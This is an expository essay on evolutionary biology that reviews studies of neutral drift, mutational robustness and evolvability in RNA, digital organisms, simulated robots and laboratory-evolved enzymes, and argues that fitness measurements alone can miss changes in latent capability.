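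The positive correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The networks were too big to search completely, so Wagner estimated a shape's evolvability by counting the new shapes bordering 100 of its sequences and multiplying that count by how common the shape is. Common shapes also tend to be robust, with a correlation of 0.64, so the multiplication itself produces some of the positive correlation. Still, the true correlation is probably positive. Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026), in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*, describe larger networks bordering more phenotypes as a regular feature of well-studied systems, including ones small enough to list in full.

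A robust shape gives a population access to more new shapes in total, but it doesn't bring any particular shape closer. Wagner also tested this, by measuring how easily a blind random walk from one shape finds another chosen in advance. Evolvability in this sense did not depend on robustness.

*A tractable genotype–phenotype map modelling the self-assembly of protein quaternary structure* points out that Wagner's argument is about the fixed layout of genotype space and leaves out how populations move through it. A network may border on thousands of phenotypes, but a real population occupies only a small part of it and can reach only a few of them.

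Draghi and colleagues built a model to deal with this, in which robustness is q, the share of all mutations that are neutral. Every other mutation leads to one of the K phenotypes that the current genotype can reach, out of P in total. The model draws a new set of K phenotypes at random at each mutation, so each new neutral genotype has a K/P chance of being adaptable. The environment then changes to favour one of the P phenotypes, and the researchers calculate how long the population takes to produce it.

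Robustness has two opposite effects on this waiting time. It increases the number of adaptable individuals, because more neutral variety builds up, but it also makes each of them less likely to get the mutation it needs. If K equals P, every individual is already adaptable, so robustness can only slow adaptation. If K is well below P, a population with very low robustness may contain no adaptable individuals, and some robustness speeds adaptation. Too much slows it again, since a population whose mutations are all neutral cannot adapt. Adaptation in this case is fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, which rises as K/P falls.

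For RNA 40 letters long, Draghi and colleagues estimate that K is about 19 and P is more than 60,000, so the condition for robustness to help is easily met. At these values, if all shapes were equally easy to reach, fewer than one neutral genotype in 3,000 would be adaptable to a given new demand. In their simulations of evolving RNA populations, adaptation was fastest at intermediate robustness, as the model predicted. The result also held when they changed the model's less realistic assumptions, for example by letting a neutral mutation replace only part of the neighbourhood.

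In the model, a larger population or a higher mutation rate makes robustness more likely to slow adaptation. This is probably because a very large population contains adaptable individuals even when robustness is low, so it gains less from neutral variety.

### Neutrality that opens nothing new

In all of these cases, a neutral mutation changes what later mutations can do, but not all neutral mutations do this. Srivastava and colleagues analyse two artificial systems, by Weiß and Ahnert, that isolate the difference. A genotype is a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, where 2 means "stop", and the phenotype is whatever comes before the first 2. The strings 012002 and 012112 both have the phenotype 01, and any digit after the first 2 can change without changing the phenotype.

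In the first version of the system, the stop can mutate. If it changes to 0, the first string becomes 010002, with the phenotype 01000, and the second becomes 010112, with the phenotype 01011. So the result of this mutation depends on how the unread letters have drifted. In the second version, the first stop can neither mutate nor move, so the unread letters are never read. The neutral networks are the same size in both versions, but with strings of six letters, the network for 01 borders 18 other phenotypes in the first version and only 2 in the second.

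This strongly affects how easily a population gets stuck. Srivastava and colleagues show that if each phenotype's fitness is random, a network bordering on e other phenotypes has a 1/(e + 1) chance of being a peak, with nothing fitter one step away. That chance is about 5% for the first version of the network above and 33% for the second. Both versions have the same number of neutral genotypes and the same number of neutral mutations, so those counts would not reveal the difference.

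Spare parts can create the same kind of useless neutrality. An aircraft with two identical pumps survives the loss of either one and works the same whichever is lost. Biologists call this redundancy, and use "degeneracy" for parts that can replace each other in some situations but do different things in others, like the two routes for breaking down glucose. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degenerate neutrality creates evolvable fitness landscapes*, compared the two in a model of a transport fleet with 32 vehicles and 16 types of task.

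Each vehicle could do two types of task. The redundant fleets contained groups of vehicles with identical abilities, while any two vehicles in the degenerate fleets shared at most part of their abilities. A mutation replaced one vehicle with another that was useless for the current tasks, and the rest of the fleet then rearranged its work as well as it could. The change counted as neutral if performance stayed within 5% of the best possible. After 20,000 steps of exploration, researchers had found an average of 1,309 neutral designs for the degenerate fleets and 576 for the redundant ones. The degenerate fleets also bordered on at least ten times as many distinct phenotypes as the redundant ones.

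The difference in network size does not explain this gap, because the degenerate fleets were far more evolvable even at similar network sizes. When Whitacre and Bender added more vehicles, both kinds of fleet gained neutral designs, but only the degenerate ones gained many new phenotypes. The reason is probably symmetry. Losing any one of several identical vehicles has the same effect on the fleet, but when the vehicles have different second abilities, the effect depends on which one is lost. Whitacre reports the same pattern in a later model of proteins, in which both kinds of system had the same total amount of each function.

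We can learn less from the fleet model about useful novelty. Every phenotype it counts is one in which the fleet fails its current tasks, and Whitacre and Bender treat the variety of these phenotypes only as a precondition for innovation. I am also wary of Whitacre's broader claim that *only* degeneracy makes robust systems evolvable, because the redundant fleets in the model had to stay redundant. In nature, some degeneracy comes from redundancy, because a gene can be copied by accident and the spare copy can then drift and take on a new function.

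### Looking for a trend in evolved robots

If drift changes what a population can do next, its prospects might improve during a plateau. Smith and colleagues at the University of Sussex looked for this in simulated robots. Each robot had to drive to a white triangle and ignore a white square under highly variable lighting. A small neural network controlled the robot, and the genotype was a list of numbers describing the network. Populations of 100 evolved by mutation and selection.

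In the run the researchers studied most closely, fitness was level from about generation 100 to generation 477 and then rose quickly to the maximum. The genotypes changed a lot during the plateau, so the population was not simply stuck. The researchers scored 100,000 mutants of the best individual from each generation. Neither the share of better mutants nor the average fitness of the top quarter showed any clear trend during the plateau. Results were similar across 20 runs, with possible increases in three.

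They also restarted evolution from populations saved at generations 100, 200, 300, 400 and 477, five times each. If the population had been getting closer to success, the later restarts should have been faster. The median times to success were 1,522, 1,464, 932, 1,093 and 1,597 generations, with no significant differences. Even from generation 477, just as the original run began to improve, the fastest restart took 290 generations. This suggests that the original run succeeded by luck rather than because earlier changes had brought the population closer to success.

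These tests could easily have missed a moderate change. In some cases, restart times from a single population ranged from a few hundred generations to more than 10,000, and five restarts are too few to average out that variation. The mutant counts could have missed a change too, because a typical restart, with 100 offspring per generation, produced roughly 90,000 to 160,000 offspring before it succeeded. If the decisive mutation is that rare, a sample of 100,000 mutants might contain one example or none, and would not reveal a doubling of its frequency. Fitness was also so noisy that repeated tests of one unchanged genotype covered almost the whole range of best scores seen on the plateau.

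### Banning neutral moves

A more direct test of whether neutral changes matter is to forbid them. Smith and colleagues cite an experiment in which Vassilev and Miller evolved digital circuits to multiply two-bit numbers. Runs that allowed neutral changes consistently reached higher fitness than runs that forbade them.

*Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) did the same with logical functions, using computer scientist Leslie Valiant's model of evolution. The goal of the search is to match a hidden rule that turns a row of yes/no inputs into one yes/no answer. The search uses only an overall score, from −1 to 1, for how well each candidate agrees with the rule on 1,000 random inputs. A mutation counts as beneficial if it raises the score by at least 0.01, and as neutral if it changes the score by less. Normally the search takes a beneficial mutation if there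 is one and a neutral one if there isn't.

Banning neutral moves greatly reduced success on majority rules, which return yes when at least half of the inputs are yes. With neutral moves, 60% of runs succeeded at 50 inputs. Without them, 60% succeeded at 10 inputs and none at 20 or more. The ban also made parity rules, which return yes when an odd number of chosen inputs are yes, unreachable at every size. This was a small loss, because the search had already failed at parity above five inputs when neutral moves were allowed.

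The results for majority rules are striking, but the ban on neutral mutations did more than stop drift. It also blocked real gains smaller than 0.01 and ended a run the first time no mutation passed the threshold, even if another random sample of inputs would have revealed one. In their methods, Fidalgo and Ye report only five runs per setting for this experiment. One result went the other way. With 10 inputs, banning neutral mutations raised success from 40% to 80% for rules that answer "yes" if any of several conditions holds, where a condition may be that an input is "no". Their conclusion that neutral mutations are "essential" therefore fits majority rules better than it fits the experiment as a whole.

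### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because neutral changes alter different things in different systems. In RNA, they alter the same letters that determine how the next mutant folds. In a redundant fleet, or a string whose stop cannot mutate, the parts that vary have no influence on what happens next. Counting neutral mutations cannot distinguish these cases, which may be why programmers who simply added neutrality to evolutionary algorithms got mixed results.

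In the RNA studies, Wagner and Draghi and colleagues found that neighbourhoods differ from place to place, while in the robot study, Smith and colleagues looked for a steady improvement over time. Drift can produce the differences without the improvement, because selection cannot favour a genotype for a mutation that has not happened yet. The theory predicts a steady trend only toward an equilibrium level of robustness, so a population already near that level would show no trend.

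The size of the mutations may also matter. In the RNA studies, a mutation changed one letter. In the robot experiments, each number in the genotype had a 4% chance of changing, so a typical genotype of 171 numbers changed in about seven places at once. Similar parents would then have had many of the same possible offspring, which would tend to reduce any differences between their neighbourhoods.

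In the parity problem, drift can change a system's potential and still be of little use. Any two different parity rules agree on exactly half of all possible combinations of input values, so apart from sampling error every wrong candidate scores 0, whether it has one input wrong or all of them. A candidate with one input wrong is a single mutation from a perfect score, but it scores the same as every other wrong candidate. With five inputs, five of the 32 candidates are one mutation away, so a drifting search soon reaches one. With 20 inputs, only 20 of more than a million are, so drift usually takes much longer to reach one.

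## The argument that fitness alone cannot reveal the change

However carefully we read the score in the parity problem, it will not tell a candidate close to the answer from one far away. The same reasoning applies to organisms and other systems, and has four premises:

1. The evaluator's verdict depends only on the measured fitness of the system as it stands, in one fixed test setting.
2. Different genotypes share that fitness.
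3. Some of these equally fit genotypes differ in latent capability or latent potential.
4. Systems do move from one such genotype to another.

Therefore the evaluator will miss some real changes in what a system can do, or could come to do.

### What follows by logic alone

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that fitness alone cannot reveal the differences. Let F(g) be the fitness of genotype g, and let h be the evaluator's rule for turning a fitness into a verdict. If F(a) = F(b), then h(F(a)) = h(F(b)) for every possible h, because the rule receives the same input for both genotypes. Repeating the measurements doesn't help if their errors have the same distribution for both.

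This result is fairly weak because it doesn't establish how many such pairs exist, how large their differences are, or whether anything has changed at all. If a population stays at genotype a forever, the evaluator misses nothing by being unable to tell a from b. Whether this inability matters in practice therefore depends on premise 4, which only evidence about real systems can establish.

RNA already provides good evidence for premise 3, since sequences with the same shape have very different neighbours. A more extreme case comes from digital organisms, which are short computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for space and processing time. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues evolved populations of these programs for about 30,000 generations. The environment always rewarded the same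 logical tasks for some populations, while for others it switched between those tasks and a different set about every 30 generations.

The researchers then took the most common program from each population and tested every version of it with one or two changed instructions, more than three million versions per program. They counted how many were perfectly adapted to the opposite environment. The median count was about 45,800 for programs from the switching environment and 1 for programs from a constant one. Two programs that perform the same rewarded tasks may still copy themselves at slightly different speeds, so their fitness may not be exactly equal. But nobody could have guessed such a large difference in the counts from the tasks the programs performed.

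### Testing altered copies

Premise 1 describes a choice made by the evaluator. An evaluator could also measure mutants, try other environments or follow a population for many generations, and fitness can then be very informative.

Suppose two genotypes are equally fit, but 3 in 10 mutants of the first gain some function and no mutants of the second do. We have one of the two genotypes and don't know which. If it is the first, each random mutant has a 0.7 chance of lacking the function, so the chance that nine all lack it is 0.7 to the power 9, or about 4%. Testing nine mutants would therefore identify the first genotype about 96% of the time. Developers can test slightly altered copies of a language model in much the same way.

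The evaluator has to test the mutants for the function itself. If the function has no use in the present environment, the mutants that have it will be no fitter than the others, so measuring fitness would miss it again. The evaluator therefore needs some idea of what to look for.

The number of mutants we must test also depends on how rare the useful ones are. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, we must test roughly three divided by their share of all mutants, or about 300 if the share is 1 in 100 and 30,000 if it is 1 in 10,000. In Kumawat and colleagues' experiment, about 1.5% of the mutants of a typical program from the switching environment were adapted to the opposite one, so 200 random mutants would usually include at least one. For a typical program from the constant environment, we would have to test nearly all of the three million.

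The number of mutants to test grows rapidly with each additional mutation. An RNA sequence of 100 letters has 300 single mutants, 44,550 double mutants, about 4.4 million triple mutants and about 318 million with four changes. Even testing all 300 single mutants would not show whether the sequence is two mutations from a new function or four.

Changing the environment can take less work, because mutation and selection in the population then do the searching. Kumawat and colleagues measured how long a lineage took to become perfectly adapted again after each switch. The median was about a third of a generation when the environment switched every 30 generations, so the required mutants had probably often appeared before the switch. The median rose to about two generations when the environment switched every 300 generations.

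### Robustness shows up in growth

Sometimes an evaluator can learn about mutants without testing them individually. Suppose that half of all offspring carry a mutation, and that every mutant either dies or is as fit as its parent. If 60% of genotype A's mutants survive, then 80% of all its offspring survive (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8). If 80% of genotype B's mutants survive, then 90% of all its offspring survive. Even if both genotypes copy themselves at the same speed, B's descendants will leave on average 12.5% more surviving offspring each generation than A's, provided that they inherit B's robustness. In a mixture that starts with equal numbers of each, B's descendants will make up 76% of the population after ten generations and 91% after twenty.

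One can also calculate robustness from growth. Let f be the population's average fitness as a fraction of an unmutated individual's, and m the share of offspring that mutate. Rearranging an equation from van Nimwegen and colleagues gives the share of mutations that are neutral as 1 − (1 − f)/m. For B this is 1 − 0.1/0.5, which is the original 80%. One has to know the mutation rate and the fitness of unmutated individuals, because otherwise slow growth might just be due to slow copying.

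For over 30 years, population geneticists relied on a formula that excluded this effect. Kimura and Maruyama calculated in 1966 that a population's average fitness is that of its fastest replicator times e^(−µ), where µ is the average number of mutations per offspring. By this formula, two genotypes with the same replication speed and mutation rate would grow equally well whatever their mutants were like. Wilke and Adami (2003), in *Evolution of mutational robustness*, point out that the formula holds only if the fastest replicator has no neutral mutations, an assumption Kimura and Maruyama stated clearly.

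The effect almost disappears when mutations are rare, as it did for RNA. If only one offspring in 1,000 mutates, the surviving shares in the example differ by 0.02%, which is at the limit of the best measurements described earlier.

Growth also mixes robustness with speed. Wilke and Adami give an example where A copies itself 10% faster than B, but 40% of A's mutations are lethal and only 20% of B's are. At mutation rate µ, the share of offspring without a lethal mutation is e^(−0.4µ) for A and e^(−0.2µ) for B. The two grow equally fast when µ is ln(1.1)/0.2, or about 0.48. A grows faster below that rate, and B grows faster above it. At 0.48, an evaluator who measured only growth would find A and B equal, although they differ in both speed and robustness. So growth at a single mutation rate can also hide differences, and the evaluator would need to measure it at a second rate to detect this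 one.

### Survival of the flattest

In 2001, researchers showed with digital organisms that robustness can outweigh even a large advantage in copying speed. As Wilke and Adami describe the experiment, 40 strains evolved for 1,000 generations at a low mutation rate and, separately, at a high one. The researchers chose the 12 pairs with the biggest differences in copying speed and made the two strains in each pair compete. In all 12, the strain that evolved at the low rate copied itself at least 50% faster than the other, and in two pairs it was more than ten times faster. The faster strain won every time at low mutation rates but went extinct every time at high ones.

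This happened because the faster strains were on high, narrow peaks of the fitness landscape, where most mutations are harmful. The slower strains were on lower but flatter peaks, so more of their mutants did nearly as well as the original. According to Caltech, the researchers named the effect "survival of the flattest" as a play on "survival of the fittest". They could predict the mutation rate at which the winner would change from each strain's average fitness at different mutation rates, but not from the speed of an individual program alone.

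The experiment is good evidence against relying on copying speed alone. It is not an example of deceptive flatness, because the researchers chose pairs with unequal speeds, and the strains had evolved under different mutation rates rather than drifting apart on a plateau.

The mutation rate at which the winner changes is also less certain than the effect itself. Comas, Moya and González-Candelas (2005), in *Validating viral quasispecies with digital organisms*, repeated the competitions and confirmed the main result, but found that the switching point depended on the priorities the software assigned to the programs at the start. When they drew new random priorities for each competition, the average switching point rose from 1.4 to 2.0 mutations per genome per generation. For one pair it fell from about 3.5 to 0.5, and another pair showed no clear pattern. RNA viruses usually have about one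 mutation per genome or fewer, so Comas and colleagues warn against applying the figures from digital organisms to them.

To find out what made the flat strains robust, Franklin, LaBar and Adami (2019), in *Mapping the Peaks*, repeated the original experiment and measured the effects of one to four mutations on both kinds of program. As expected, the flat programs had more neutral mutations and fewer harmful ones, but surprisingly they also had more lethal mutations. The researchers conclude that these programs became robust by minimising the harmful variation that offspring can inherit. Lethal mutations don't add to this variation, because a dead mutant can't pass its defect to offspring as a weakened one can.

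An experimenter who counted only dead mutants would therefore have ranked the two kinds of program in the wrong order. Lethal mutations also don't always become more common. *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics* reports that in simulations of neural networks that copy themselves, lethal mutations became rarer over time while neutral and slightly harmful ones became more common. Growth can show that a population tolerates mutations well, but an evaluator has to look at the mutants to find out why.

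Whether any of this contradicts premise 1 depends on what "fitness" means. Tejero, Marín and Montero (2011), in *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest*, define effective fitness as copying ability times robustness. By that definition, the flatter strain is fitter at a high mutation rate, and natural selection works as usual. But *Quasispecies Theory and the Behavior of RNA Viruses* notes that virologists typically use replication ability as a stand-in for fitness, and warns that measurements of individual variants may misrepresent the population. Two genotypes that replicate equally well can differ in effective fitness, so an evaluator who reports that fitness is steady should also report how they measured it.

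Even under the broader definition, fitness does not directly show what mutants could do in other environments, because growth depends on how many mutants survive and how well they do in the current one. In Kumawat and colleagues' experiment, the number of mutants adapted to the opposite environment did not correlate significantly with the number that could not copy themselves. Draghi and colleagues showed that robustness can either speed up or slow down adaptation, so an evaluator who correctly infers robustness from growth still does not know how evolvable the population is.

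### How rare exact ties are

One could also object to premise 2. In a model where fitness depends only on the shape of an RNA molecule, genotypes often have exactly the same fitness. In a living cell, a mutation can slightly change the energy needed to make a protein or the time needed to copy a gene, so two genotypes may almost never have exactly the same fitness. Østman and Adami, in *Predicting Evolution and Visualizing High–dimensional Fitness Landscapes*, add that selection in a large population can act on very small differences, which leaves fewer neutral paths.

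They also report that adding genes to the NK model, a standard artificial landscape in which each of N genes interacts with K others, made the number of separate peaks grow exponentially but produced no neutral ridges. This is weak evidence about real organisms, because the NK model builds fitness from random decimals between 0 and 1, so exact ties between neighbours are practically impossible however many genes there are.

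The argument still works if we weaken premise 2 to require only that the evaluator cannot distinguish the genotypes by measuring them, but the conclusion becomes weaker too. If their fitness is exactly equal, no one using fitness alone can detect a difference in potential, even in principle. If it is only nearly equal, we can conclude only that a particular test, with a particular number of measurements, did not detect a difference between the genotypes. Suppose single measurements of fitness have a standard deviation of 1%. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1% at the usual significance level then requires about 1,570 measurements of each genotype, and a difference of 0.01% requires about 157,000.

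A virus experiment shows how much an evaluation's result can depend on the test and the budget. In *Selection for Robustness in Mutagenized RNA Viruses*, Sanjuán, Cuevas and colleagues (2007) studied two populations of vesicular stomatitis virus that had each spent about 100 generations adapting to the same laboratory conditions. They first measured the fitness of 12 clones from each population and found no significant difference between the averages, but the variance was 30 times higher in population A than in population B. An evaluator who kept only the averages would have missed the best evidence that the populations differed.

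The researchers then estimated the fitness of 1,000 clones from each population from the size of the holes they made in a layer of cells. In this larger sample, B's average was significantly *higher*, yet A won when the two populations competed directly. This is probably because A contained the fittest variants along with many poor ones, which lowered its average but did not prevent the fittest from taking over.

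Finally, the researchers repeated the competition with a chemical that causes mutations. As they raised the dose, A's advantage shrank, and above about 30 micrograms per millilitre B won. A second chemical also shifted the competition toward B. To check that B was more robust, they grew 24 lineages from each population under conditions that let harmful mutations build up. A's lineages lost more fitness, and the average harmful mutation was about seven times as damaging in A as in B. So the two populations looked equal in a small sample, B was ahead in a large one, and the winner of a direct competition depended on the mutation rate.

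A difference in fitness also does not by itself show what a system could do. If one genotype has a fitness of 1.0000 and another 1.0001, an evaluator can't tell from those values which is closer to a new function, or whether either is close to one. The evaluator would need separate evidence that connects fitness to the ability in question. The rarity of exact ties is therefore a good objection to the strict logical argument, but it does little to help an evaluator who has only scores.

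### How far systems move

Premise 4 requires movement between genotypes that differ in some ability, and the amount of movement depends on the time available. If one offspring in 1,000 carries a new neutral mutation, a lineage will accumulate about one every 1,000 generations. Suppose that each mutation replaces a random 30% of the phenotypes one mutation away. Two mutations, which take about 2,000 generations to accumulate, will then replace about half of those phenotypes. An evaluator who compares a population's fitness with its ancestor's will probably miss such a change after 10,000 generations, but after only 50 there will usually be no change of this kind to miss.

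Viruses can accumulate neutral mutations much faster. Comas and colleagues list a rate of about one mutation per genome per round of copying for vesicular stomatitis virus. If a third of those mutations were neutral, a lineage would gain two neutral ones in about six rounds.

A population can also leave the plateau and cross a fitness valley. Østman and Adami simulated a population of 100 that could reach a target genotype by a long neutral path or by a shorter path of two mutations, the first of which cut fitness from 1 to 0.7. Unless the mutation rate was very low, the population often took the shorter path. An evaluator who measures fitness only before and after a change would not know which path the population took. Even continuous measurements might show very little, because average fitness falls by only 1.5% when five of the 100 individuals are in the valley at once.

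The movement can also come from selection rather than chance. The programs in Kumawat and colleagues' switching environment gained their unusual neighbours through repeated selection for two sets of tasks. Two populations can therefore perform equally well today but differ in potential because only one has a history of changing conditions. An evaluator who knew that history could make a better prediction than one who knew only their present fitness.

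## Experiments on enzymes, RNA and fluorescent proteins

Laboratory evolution of single molecules is the most direct way to test whether drift changes what a system can do. Researchers can read the whole genotype, decide exactly what to select for, and raise the mutation rate far above natural levels. Most of these experiments use enzymes, molecules that speed up particular chemical reactions. The molecule an enzyme acts on is its substrate. Many enzymes also act weakly on substrates other than their main one, and biochemists call these side activities "promiscuous".

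The usual experiment has two phases. In the first, researchers copy a gene with an error-prone method, put the copies into bacteria, and test whether each resulting enzyme still does its normal job. Only the copies that pass go on to the next round. After several rounds, the genes differ in many places, but their enzymes still work. Biologists call these differences cryptic variation if they have no visible effect in the present conditions but do in others.

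In phase two, the researchers change the test. Measuring the enzymes on new substrates reveals latent capabilities. The researchers can also reveal latent potential by selecting for a new function over several more rounds and comparing the results with a control that skipped phase one.

### Side activities that changed unnoticed

Bloom, Romero and colleagues (2007) studied cytochrome P450 BM3, a bacterial enzyme that attaches oxygen to other molecules, in *Neutral genetic drift can alter promiscuous protein functions, potentially aiding functional evolution*. They used enzymes from the populations described in *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*. To survive in those populations, a mutant had to convert at least 75% as much of the substrate 12-pNCA as the original enzyme did. All mutants that met this threshold had the same chance of contributing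 to the next generation.

Half of the 44 final enzymes came from 22 separate lines, each with one gene at a time, after 25 generations. The other half came from a single population of 435 after 15 generations. The bacteria made too little of ten enzymes for accurate measurement. The remaining 34 had an average of four changed amino acids.

The researchers tested these 34 enzymes on five other substrates, including two drugs. Several had become nearly four times as active as the original on at least one substrate, and others had lost activity by a similar factor. Activity on 12-pNCA changed much less. Experiments that select directly for a new activity in this enzyme have typically increased it 10- to 40-fold, so drift is much less effective than deliberate selection, but a four-fold change is still large without selection. These differences in capability were latent, since testing the enzymes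 on new substrates was enough to reveal them.

The drift was neutral by design, because the test was pass or fail and every enzyme that passed was treated equally. The same mutations might not be neutral in a wild bacterium. The biochemist Dan Tawfik, who reviewed the paper, pointed out that P450 enzymes usually act on many substrates. Bloom and colleagues agreed that there was no strong reason to think 12-pNCA resembles their natural substrates.

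An evaluator would have seen some of the change by looking at the 12-pNCA measurements instead of just pass or fail. About 62% of the variation among the enzymes was a general rise or fall in activity on all six substrates, including 12-pNCA. Another 20% was a shift in preference between two chemical families of substrate. But an evaluator could not tell from a lower 12-pNCA reading alone whether an enzyme had become less active on all six substrates or had come to prefer the other family.

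Gains and losses were about equally common on three of the five new substrates. On a fourth, most enzymes improved, and on the fifth, which closely resembles 12-pNCA, activity stayed near or above the original level. Another reviewer, Fyodor Kondrashov, objected to the claim in the paper's original title that drift "can aid" the evolution of new functions. He argued that "can inhibit" would be just as accurate, because a side activity is as likely to fall as to rise before it becomes useful. Bloom and colleagues changed the title but replied that drift increases the variety in a population, which gives selection more variants to act on.

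Both points are right, but one applies to populations and the other to single lineages. Suppose drift doubles a side activity in half of a population and halves it in the other half. Selection for that activity can then favor the better half, leaving the population with twice the activity it had before the drift. A single lineage has no variants to select among, so it is as likely to end up worse as better.

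Enzymes with more mutations also tended to have changed more in activity, which suggests that further drift would produce larger differences, but the evidence is weak. The correlation was only 0.22 across all six substrates combined and was significant for just one substrate on its own. The combined result is also less certain than it looks, because activities on similar substrates tend to change together and are not independent evidence.

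Amitai, Gupta and Tawfik obtained a similar result in 2007 with serum paraoxonase, an enzyme that mainly breaks down compounds called lactones. According to Bloom and colleagues, mutations that had little effect on this main activity could alter the enzyme's side activities. These changes are again differences in latent capability, and the mutations were neutral only to the extent that a small effect on the main activity doesn't matter.

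Rix, Watkins-Dulaney and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable continuous evolution for the generation of diverse enzyme variants*, evolved part of a tryptophan-making enzyme from a heat-loving bacterium in yeast cells that needed it to grow. Phase one was clearly not neutral, because the enzyme had to adapt to working at a lower temperature and without its usual partner protein. This took 90 to 130 generations in the ten cultures that fully succeeded, which then continued for about 40 generations without increased demands. The resulting enzymes differed in how well they handled relatives of their normal substrate, but adaptation could have caused these differences as easily as drift.

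Their experiment also shows how growth can hide differences in an enzyme's main activity. Of 16 versions tested in yeast, 12 supported growth about as well as the yeast's own enzyme. The researchers then made nine versions that supported strong growth in bacteria, and only three were more active than an earlier engineered enzyme. Some of this variation may reflect how much of each enzyme the bacteria produced. It would also be expected if the yeast had enough tryptophan that a better enzyme no longer made them grow faster.

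### A head start for an RNA enzyme

Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), in *Cryptic genetic variation promotes rapid evolutionary adaptation in an RNA enzyme*, also tested latent potential. They used an RNA molecule from the bacterium *Azoarcus* that cuts other RNA molecules. In the first phase, two populations, A and B, evolved for ten generations with about one new mutation per molecule per generation. Population B was also exposed to a chemical that disrupts RNA folding. Selection kept only molecules that could still cut the normal substrate. Neither population's activity differed significantly between the first and last rounds, although by the last round more than 99% of the molecules carried at least one mutation.

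The researchers then gave both populations a new substrate, in which a sulphur atom replaced an oxygen atom at the place where the enzyme cuts. A control population started from the original RNA. All three evolved for eight generations under the same conditions, with a mutation rate of only about 0.16 per molecule per generation. By the fifth generation, when the gap was widest, activity had increased about eight times as fast in A as in the control, and about six times as fast in B. The control also improved significantly by the eighth generation.

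Most of the improvement in B came from a genotype with four mutations, which the researchers call Azo*. It cuts the new substrate about 2.3 times as fast as the original RNA. The researchers found no complete Azo* in A or B at the end of phase one, but many molecules in B already had two or three of its four mutations. In the control's first generation, no sampled molecule had three, and less than 1% had two. Without selection, a molecule in the control would gain only about 1.3 mutations in eight generations, so it had little chance of acquiring all four. Population B therefore had more latent potential, because drift had brought many of its molecules within one or two mutations of a much better enzyme.

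Phase one was neutral for the populations' average activity, but probably not for every mutation. When the researchers added each of the four Azo* mutations separately to the original RNA, one reduced its normal activity by a third. Two others reduced it by 28% and 17%, and the fourth raised it by 14%, but these three differences were not statistically significant. Some of the mutations that helped later may therefore have been slightly harmful at first, and survived because phase one was too short for selection to remove them.

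Population A improved even though its most successful genotype had lost several letters and could not cut the new substrate on its own. This genotype became active when mixed with working RNA enzymes, so testing it in isolation would not have revealed this ability.

The experiment is good evidence that cryptic variation can speed up adaptation, and the sequences show how it happened. The size of the effect is less certain because, with only one control population, we cannot tell how much the speed of adaptation varies by chance among populations that start without variation.

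RNA enzymes can also lose robustness while their activity improves. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012), in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, measured the robustness of a population of RNA enzymes during selection towards a new optimum. Robustness fell, mainly because a genotype less robust than the original took over. Tracking activity alone would not have revealed this loss.

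### A worse start and a better finish

Long versions of phase one have already occurred in nature, where related species often have enzymes with the same main activity but quite different sequences. Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019), in *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, used four related bacterial enzymes that break down penicillin-like antibiotics and differed at most twofold in how efficiently they did this. The researchers evolved all four for a side activity, PMH, the breaking of a different kind of chemical bond. In each round they screened 396 mutants of each enzyme and continued with the best.

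The enzyme with the highest initial PMH activity, VIM2, improved only four-fold in two rounds. Two of the others, NDM1 and EBL1, improved 210-fold and 310-fold and overtook it. The researchers continued with VIM2 and NDM1 for eight more rounds, until neither was improving much. NDM1 had started about four times worse than VIM2 and finished about 28 times better. It improved roughly 3,600-fold in total, compared with 35-fold for VIM2.

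Testing the enzymes for PMH activity before selection began would have revealed a latent capability but led to the wrong choice, since VIM2 was better at first. NDM1 had more potential to improve, largely through one mutation that replaced the amino acid at position 93. This mutation increased PMH activity about 25-fold in NDM1 but reduced it three-fold in VIM2, and several of NDM1's later improvements worked only once the mutation was present.

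NDM1's success also depended on temperature. The experiment took place at 30°C. When the researchers produced the evolved enzymes at 37°C, the NDM1 versions did significantly worse, while the VIM2 versions kept about the same activity.

Baier and colleagues ran only one long series of rounds per enzyme, because repeating them all was not feasible. Luck could therefore have decided the final result. But they repeated the first round three times for each of the two enzymes, and most of the improved mutants had changes at the same positions as before, so luck is unlikely to explain at least the early difference.

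The experiment provides much less evidence about drift. The four enzymes diverged long ago, and natural selection may since have adapted them to different hosts or antibiotics. Without their common ancestor, it is also impossible to tell whether NDM1 gained evolutionary potential or VIM2 lost it. The results show that enzymes with nearly the same main activity can differ greatly in that potential, but not that neutral change caused the difference.

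### Is it drift, or selection for stability?

Even in a controlled experiment, drift may not cause every change in phase one. A protein has to fold into the right shape to work, and most mutations make folding less reliable. Suppose proteins A and B are equally active, but A can lose 1 kilocalorie per mole of stability before it stops working and B can lose 3. A mutation that creates a new function but lowers stability by 2 kilocalories per mole would then disable A but not B. B also tolerates more mutations, so it tends to spread in a large population with a high mutation rate. Selection for the old function can therefore prepare a protein for a new one, even if the old function never improves.

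Bershtein, Goldin and Tawfik (2008), in *Intense Neutral Drifts Yield Robust and Evolvable Consensus Proteins*, found strong evidence for this in TEM-1, an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to the antibiotic ampicillin. They put it through 18 rounds of about two mutations per gene, with at least a million variants. One population grew with a high dose of ampicillin, one with a twentieth of that dose, and a control with none.

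Certain mutations became far more common under selection than in the control. The researchers tested five of these, plus a combination of two, and found that the mutated enzymes unfolded at temperatures 1.4 to 7.3°C higher than the original. None of these mutations measurably improved ampicillin resistance, but they spread because they compensated for damage elsewhere in the protein. One, for example, largely reversed the effect of a mutation that cuts the tolerated ampicillin dose from about 3,000 micrograms per millilitre to less than 50. In populations with many stabilising mutations, TEM-1 was substantially more likely to evolve the ability to break down another antibiotic, cefotaxime.

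Bershtein and colleagues still call the process a "neutral drift", but chance would not make the same few mutations common in populations this large, so the stabilising mutations were under selection. The stabilised enzymes had gained latent potential, which an ampicillin test on any one of them would not have revealed.

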